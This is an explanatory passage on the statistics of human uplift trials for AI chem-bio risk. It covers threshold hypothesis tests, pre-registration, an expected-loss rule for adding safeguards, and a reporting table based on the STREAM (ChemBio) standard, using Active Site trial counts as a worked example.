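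The study argues that people and settings vary too much for a single yes-or-no test, and that watching participants is more informative. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. From that observation, developers could identify a safeguard, such as refusing to give instructions for particular machines, that they could not have identified from a p-value. The argument is strong for learning how uplift works but weaker for release decisions, because it assumes that nobody uses these studies to make a "go/no-go" choice, and a safety policy with a threshold requires one.

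OpenAI also objected, alongside its 2024 study, that statistical significance is a limited measure of a model's risk. Significance depends on the number of participants as well as on how dangerous the model is. A trial with about 12,000 people per arm would usually detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 11%, while a very small trial can easily miss a fivefold uplift. Testing against R* instead of "no uplift" addresses much of this objection, but someone still has to justify R*.

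The best argument for pre-registering tests is that the developer has a stake in the result. The p-value for a small trial depends heavily on the method, so a developer who chooses the method after seeing the data can usually find one that gives the result they want. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to run a secure registry, because a public plan for a weapons-related trial could reveal dangerous methods. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that researchers should document and justify any departure from the plan. Researchers can still study mechanisms when they register a test, so the case for registration is strong for threshold decisions.

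### Deciding by expected losses

A p-value takes no account of what a mistake costs. An expected-loss rule does. Let P be the probability, given the data, that the uplift is at or above R*. Let M be the cost of releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards, and S the cost of putting those safeguards on a harmless one. The developer should add the safeguards if

P × M > (1 − P) × S

Suppose every split of the successes between the arms was equally plausible before the trial in the running example. A fivefold or greater uplift then has a prior probability of 17%, which the data raise to 26%. With that probability, the rule calls for safeguards if M is more than about three times S, whereas the threshold tests were inconclusive.

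For the Active Site trial, the same prior gives a probability of only 0.24%. Safeguards are still worthwhile if M is more than about 400 times S, which it might be for a weapon that could kill many people. So a trial can rule out a fivefold uplift at the 5% level and still not justify release without safeguards.

The rule's weakness is that someone must choose the prior and the costs. Starting from a 50% chance of a fivefold uplift instead of 17% lowers the break-even point from about 400 to about 80. A large enough M makes any trial irrelevant, and a developer could choose a small M to get the opposite result. The rule also doesn't guarantee a limit on how often dangerous models pass. It is therefore most useful before the trial, when the developer and outside experts can use it to argue about R* and the significance level. A registered test can then determine the decision.

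### What to report

Readers can check a result only if they can redo the analysis. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks, but covers human uplift studies only with preliminary advice in an appendix. The table lists what a reader needs, filled in for a test of a fivefold threshold on the Active Site data:

| Item | Active Site example | Closest requirement in *STREAM (ChemBio)* |
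|---|---|---|
| Raw counts or individual scores in each arm | 4 of 77 with LLMs, 5 of 76 without | Summary statistics and the size of any human baseline |
| Unit of randomization | Individual people | None |
| Meaning of every "±" | 95% interval for the ratio, 0.16 to 3.7 | An uncertainty measure, with the level of any confidence interval |
| Null hypothesis | R ≥ 5 | Results that would rule a capability in or out |
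| Test, and when the evaluator chose it | Exact ratio test, chosen after the trial | When the developer set the thresholds, and whether it registered them |
| Computed size | 4.8%, given nine successes | None |
| Power | 75% to clear a harmless model | Appendix only |
| Assumed biases | 5% of controls used AI, which raises the p-value from 0.009 to 0.018 | Appendix only |
| Other measures, looks and models sharing the control | Five separate tasks as well as the main outcome | Results under other test conditions |

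If the null hypothesis is "no uplift", the test's power at R* is what matters. For scores, a report should include each arm's average, standard deviation and number of people, so that readers can recalculate an interval by Fieller's method.

Under the standard, developers should also report information that no statistical list includes: disagreements about the results, how long their staff had to interpret the results before release, and a prediction of how soon a model might reach the next threshold. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and looks for places where clearer reporting would help readers.

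Some details of a weapons-related task are too dangerous to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving these to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing that party's statement. Success counts, the null hypothesis and the name of the statistical test don't help anyone build a weapon, so a developer can always publish them.
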